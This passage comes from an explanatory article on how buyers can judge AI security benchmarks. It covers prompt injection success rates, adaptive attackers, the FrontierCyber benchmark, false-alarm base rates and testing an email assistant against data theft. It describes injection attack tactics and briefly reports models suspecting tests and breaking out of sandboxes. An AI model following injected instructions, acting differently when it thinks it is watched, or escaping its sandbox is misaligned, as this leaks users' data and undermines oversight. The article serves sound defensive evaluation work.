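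Opus 5 did much better as a browser agent. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is strong evidence of improvement, but even if those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

Buyers have less information about other developers' models. A VentureBeat headline in early 2026 called Anthropic the only AI developer that publishes such numbers, although OpenAI and Google have released several models since. Anthropic's card does include results for competitors' models on a benchmark built with Gray Swan and several government institutes. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 20.0% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a 2.0% chance against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included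 some. Extra safeguards would normally have helped the competitors, so they probably don't explain Opus 5's lead. But a buyer can't tell whether the 20.0% applies to GPT-5.6 Sol alone or to the model with OpenAI's protections. Contestants had also practiced on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the competition that supplied the attacks, and Anthropic warns that this model's result isn't directly comparable.

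A product may contain more than one model. When Claude Fable 5.1's filters block certain requests, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic included this fallback in the prompt injection tests in its September card because most users will encounter the product, not the model alone. This makes the score more realistic for those users but less useful to a company that turns the fallback off or uses a different fallback model.

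### Attackers who adapt

Fixed sets of known attacks tend to make a system look safer than it is, because real attackers can change their approach when a defense stops them. Anthropic therefore warns against relying on fixed sets, and the 40 coding scenarios are part of its attempt to improve on them. The automated attacker had practiced on the same scenarios, and Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and each failed attempt may alert the defender.

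This suggests that the test overstates the risk, but it could also understate it. The attacker had practiced on earlier models, so its methods may have suited those models better than Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, some of Opus 5's advantage over it comes from being released later. An attacker that practiced on Opus 5 might do better.

How permissive the threat model is in practice also depends on whether the company built or bought its assistant. An outsider has to guess at the instructions and tools of an assistant built in-house, but could buy a copy of a popular product and practice on it for weeks without alerting anyone. The attacker could also send the same email to a thousand companies that use the product, and each company would see only one attempt.

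### Real targets without planted flaws

Most tests of security skill use flaws that the testers planted or that someone has already documented, so a high score may not mean that a model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software. In June 2026 the AI security company Irregular published the design of *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark intended to measure this ability. It gives models real targets, such as phones, databases and hosted services, with their normal defenses in place. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look.

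Each challenge has three parts. The environment is the system under attack. The objective is what the model must achieve, such as reading a protected file. The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget. Irregular hides a secret value that becomes visible only when the model achieves the objective, so Irregular can confirm a complete success without knowing the model's method in advance.

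The difficulty of a challenge is hard to judge when no solution is known. Irregular estimates difficulty before the test from features such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, the model's starting access and the likely number of steps in an attack. It then rates each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. For a phone, it starts with an estimate for the most similar software, such as a browser, and adjusts it for the device and the objective. After the test, it compares its estimates with what the models achieved.

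This is somewhat circular, because the models' results help correct the difficulty ratings that Irregular then uses to interpret those results. If every model fails a Medium challenge, the models may be weak, the challenge may really be Elite, or it may have no solution. Irregular therefore judges models on the whole set of challenges rather than any single one. This works if the difficulty estimates are too high about as often as they are too low, but it would not correct a consistent error, such as underestimating the difficulty of every phone challenge.

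Models can also get credit for partial progress. In one case, Irregular installed an app with a unique name on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way to see which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. A pass-or-fail score would record such a run as a failure. Partial credit makes the results more informative but also more dependent on judgment, because experts have to interpret many of the unfinished attacks. They do this with help from an AI system that Irregular calibrated against expert grades.

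Using current software makes the results harder to reproduce. Irregular records each version of the benchmark as a snapshot of the challenges, software versions, configurations, scoring rules and date. But it warns that a June run of one model and a September run of another aren't comparable even on the same snapshot. Between the two runs, someone may have published one of the flaws or a way to exploit it, and the newer model may have had access to that information. Saving the old software doesn't solve this, because nobody can restore the earlier state of public knowledge. Rerunning the June model in September wouldn't fully solve it either, since only the newer model could have been trained on the new information.

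Irregular still describes the benchmark as repeatable, and it is in the narrow sense that every model starts from the same position and Irregular can test several at the same time. But an outsider who wanted to check a result a year later could only check it against the logs, because they couldn't repeat the test under the same conditions.

Irregular reports that models solved some challenges and found previously unknown flaws, which it is disclosing to the affected companies. It also says newer generations of models did measurably better. However, the design post contains no scores, and Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* says a detailed report is still to come. Even with scores, a company would have to allow for its own defenses. Irregular lists challenges in which the model must avoid setting off alarms only as a possible extension, but a company with a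 good security team would already be watching for alarms.

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, and realistic targets may also help with this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. A real phone might give fewer clues than an artificial exercise, but a model told to break into it could still guess that it is being tested.

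### Rare attacks and common false alarms

Test sets often contain about as many attacks as harmless items, because researchers need enough of both to measure a filter's errors, but attacks on the assistant may be extremely rare in a company's mail. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of normal messages. The table compares its results on a balanced test with those on a million real messages, of which 100 are attacks.

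| | Balanced test | Company's mail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Normal messages | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Attacks caught | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99.0% | 0.9% |

The filter is equally good in both columns. With a detection rate r, a false alarm rate f and a share of attacks p, the share of alarms that are real is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

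Here p falls from 0.5 to 0.0001, so the small error rate on normal messages produces far more alarms than the attacks do. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter's false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. To show this with 95% confidence, a vendor would have to run more than 31,000 normal messages through the filter without a false alarm. A test with 400 harmless emails, like the one in the previous section's sample advertisement, is far too small.

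Overall accuracy doesn't help, since a filter that never blocked anything would classify 99.99% of these million messages correctly. Vendors should report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, so buyers can put the share of attacks in their own traffic into the formula. Buyers rarely know that share exactly, but they can try several plausible values. With 1,000 attacks in a million messages instead of 100, about 9% of the alarms would be real.

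The harm from 9,999 false alarms depends on what happens after each one. If an employee spends two minutes checking each message, the checks take about 333 hours. Employees who almost always find nothing may also start approving messages without reading them. AWS describes a similar effect in security teams, where false alarms waste engineers' time and make them distrust the findings that matter.

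A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a slower, more careful filter examines only the messages the first one flagged, and confirms 90% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms. About 86 attacks and 100 harmless messages would remain, so 46% of the alarms would be real, but the company would miss 14 attacks instead of five. This calculation assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because an unusual but harmless email may confuse both. If either filter could block a message by itself, the company would catch more attacks but get more false alarms than with the first filter alone.

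Developers face the same trade-off when they set the limits of a filter. Anthropic says that a wider safety margin makes it more confident of catching harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and that it chose a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks were probably false alarms. They also did less harm than blocked emails would, because an older model answered the blocked requests.

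The calculation also applies to tests of security skill. Suppose that 1% of a company's 10,000 pieces of code are vulnerable. Under AWS's stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 missed 33.6% of flaws and had a false alarm rate of 10.1%. At those rates, it would find about 66 of the 100 vulnerable pieces and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Ordinary code is probably easier than AWS's samples, but the company would have to test the model on its own code to learn how much easier.

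### Why a score is not a security rating

Some researchers conclude that no benchmark can establish whether a company's AI is secure. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks measure narrow performance, that publishing them often contaminates them, and that security is a property of a whole system. A model can also be good at security tasks without being secure, as the first section showed with CyberMetric.

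Gary McGraw, one of the paper's authors, compares benchmarks to penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. In the institute's press release, *New BIML Research Finds Critical Flaws in AI Security Measurement* (2026), he calls penetration testing a "badness-ometer". If the experts get in, the system is bad, but if they fail, it may be secure or they may have missed something.

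The institute also cites UC Berkeley research showing that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task. Their scoring was weak, but the research doesn't show that published scores came from such exploits. CAISI found very few successful exploits in its Cybench logs.

The institute recommends the approach that worked for ordinary software instead of a meter. Over 30 years, companies moved from testing finished programs to examining their code and design, and then to setting standards for the development process. The institute wants AI developers to control their training data, study the inside of models and identify which security practices reliably reduce risk. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, quoted the paper's summary in *On AI Security* (2026) and called the paper a "good report".

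The last recommendation is hard to follow without measurement. To find out which practices reduce risk, someone has to compare systems built with and without them, and counting successful attacks is one of the few ways to compare them. A company can also follow a good process and still ship an assistant that leaks data.

The researchers at Princeton University are more optimistic about measurement. They point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service, with targets that depend on the severity of the failure, and suggest that something similar could guide decisions about deploying AI. This is a good model for accidents, such as an assistant sending a report to the wrong customer. It fits attacks less well, because an attacker, unlike a worn part, looks for the conditions under which a failure will do the most damage.

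The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The institute accepts that benchmarks can compare models on specific tasks, but objects to treating the scores as security ratings. A company choosing a coding agent can reasonably prefer Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 after seeing that attackers using the same probes succeeded in 4 scenarios against Opus 5 and 15 against Opus 4.8. But the company can't conclude that an agent built on Opus 5 would be secure, or that 10% of its own tasks would be vulnerable.

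### Fitting a test to the email assistant

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft NIST published in August 2026, describes a method for designing tests around a particular use. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Like a decathlon, an assessment consists of several events, which produce data about the qualities an organization wants to measure. The draft was open for comments until October 6.

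In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) describes the four stages of NIST's draft method. An organization states its objectives and organizes the evaluation around them, defines and builds the tests, runs them and measures the results, and then interprets and questions the findings. The draft doesn't provide a standard list of tests, because AI systems and their uses vary too much. Marks says the draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target.

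For the email assistant, the objectives start with the threat model from the first section, an outsider who can only send emails and wants the customer list. The company should add how many attempts it expects the outsider to get and which results it couldn't accept. It might tolerate a leaked meeting time but not a leaked list. An alert would help only if it came before the list left the company.

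Next, the company writes down the deployed configuration and compares it with the benchmark's. Suppose the assistant runs on Opus 5 and the company is considering Anthropic's coding result as evidence.

| Field | Anthropic's coding test | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Working on code | Handling email and customer records |
| Attacker | Practiced on the same scenarios with earlier models | Knows roughly what the assistant does |
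| Attempts | 200 per scenario | Perhaps ten before someone notices |
| Safeguards | None, or probes | Spam filter, and an employee approves outgoing mail |
| Success | The model follows a hidden instruction | Customer data leaves the company |

Some of these differences make the assistant safer than the test suggests, because it faces ten attempts instead of 200 and an employee might stop a suspicious message. The difference in task could make it more or less safe, and the results for Opus 4.6 show that this effect can be very large. The coding result is therefore a reason to try Opus 5 first, but it doesn't estimate how often the assistant would leak data. A prompt injection benchmark with email tasks would be a better starting point for that.

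The company can then run a sample of that benchmark on its own system. It would copy the assistant, give the copy invented customer records, and redirect all outgoing mail to a test account. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends using the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production, and sending attacks through the whole system so that the test includes the filters. Here, that means emailing the attacks to the assistant from outside instead of pasting them into a prompt. The testers should also rewrite generic attacks as requests for customer records, and check the mail log to see which attacks succeeded.

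Some parts of the system need tests without the model. If the assistant should never export more than one customer record at a time, the testers can send a request for the whole list directly to the records system. If the system returns the list, the limit exists only in the assistant's instructions, and an attacker who gets the assistant to ignore them can take every record. The testers can also test the employee who approves messages, perhaps with an urgent request at the end of a long day. OWASP also advises first checking that each control works under normal conditions. Otherwise, a control that was never switched on could look like one that an attack defeated.

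The Princeton researchers would add variations that involve no attack, such as reworded requests, changed data formats and tools that fail. They found that most agents can't tell which tasks they will get wrong, so the company shouldn't rely on the assistant to ask for help when it is unsure. The researchers also distinguish automation from augmentation, in which a person stays involved. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to draft messages for an employee but not to send them by itself. If the company later removes the approval step to save time, it will need a new evaluation even though the model is the same.

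A small sample leaves considerable uncertainty. If the company tries 60 cases and none succeeds, up to about 5% of similar cases could still succeed. That result is still more relevant than a precise figure for a different system. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings, so the report should state them, for example that nobody tested attachments.

The company should repeat the tests after any change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or filters. Recording the model's version isn't enough, because two products can share a model and differ only in their safeguards, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do. The company should also rerun the old configuration whenever the test itself changes. In Anthropic's July card, Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests as a coding agent. In the September card, after updates to the evaluation, the same model refused 83.6%, while the new Mythos 5.1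 refused 90.3%. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with the July figure would suggest an improvement of about one point, but the difference was almost seven points on the same version of the test.

### Standard tests and tailored tests

The closer a test is to one company's system, the less it reveals about anyone else's. If every buyer used its own emails, attackers and definition of success, vendors couldn't publish a result that applied to all of them, and researchers couldn't track progress from year to year. A standard benchmark makes both possible. It also spreads the work of finding faulty items over many users, whereas few people outside the company will check a tailored test.

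Standard tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting one prompt injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the results no longer distinguished them. A low score on such a test would still be alarming, but the test doesn't help a buyer choose between the leading models.

A company that tailors a benchmark to its deployment can still run three competing products on the same 60 cases and compare them with one another, but it cannot compare its results with published scores. The main obstacle to comparing the products is the small number of cases. If attacks truly succeed in 10% of cases against one product and 20% against another, a 60-case test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. A standard benchmark with thousands of items could easily detect a difference that large, but it might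 test the wrong kind of attack for the company's deployment.

Tailoring can also hide a poor result, because a vendor that designs a test around "the customer's needs" could leave out whatever its product handles badly. Marks suggests asking what the testers wanted to find out, why they chose those measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what they didn't test. These questions are most useful when the buyer writes down its threat model before seeing the vendor's results.

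Using both kinds of test often makes sense. A buyer can use standard scores to narrow a long list of products to a few, then run its own cases on those. NIST's ARIA program similarly combines methods, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. It tests the model, has people attack it, and then studies it in the field. A small company may not be able to afford all of this, but companies with similar assistants could share a private set of test cases and each add a few of their own.
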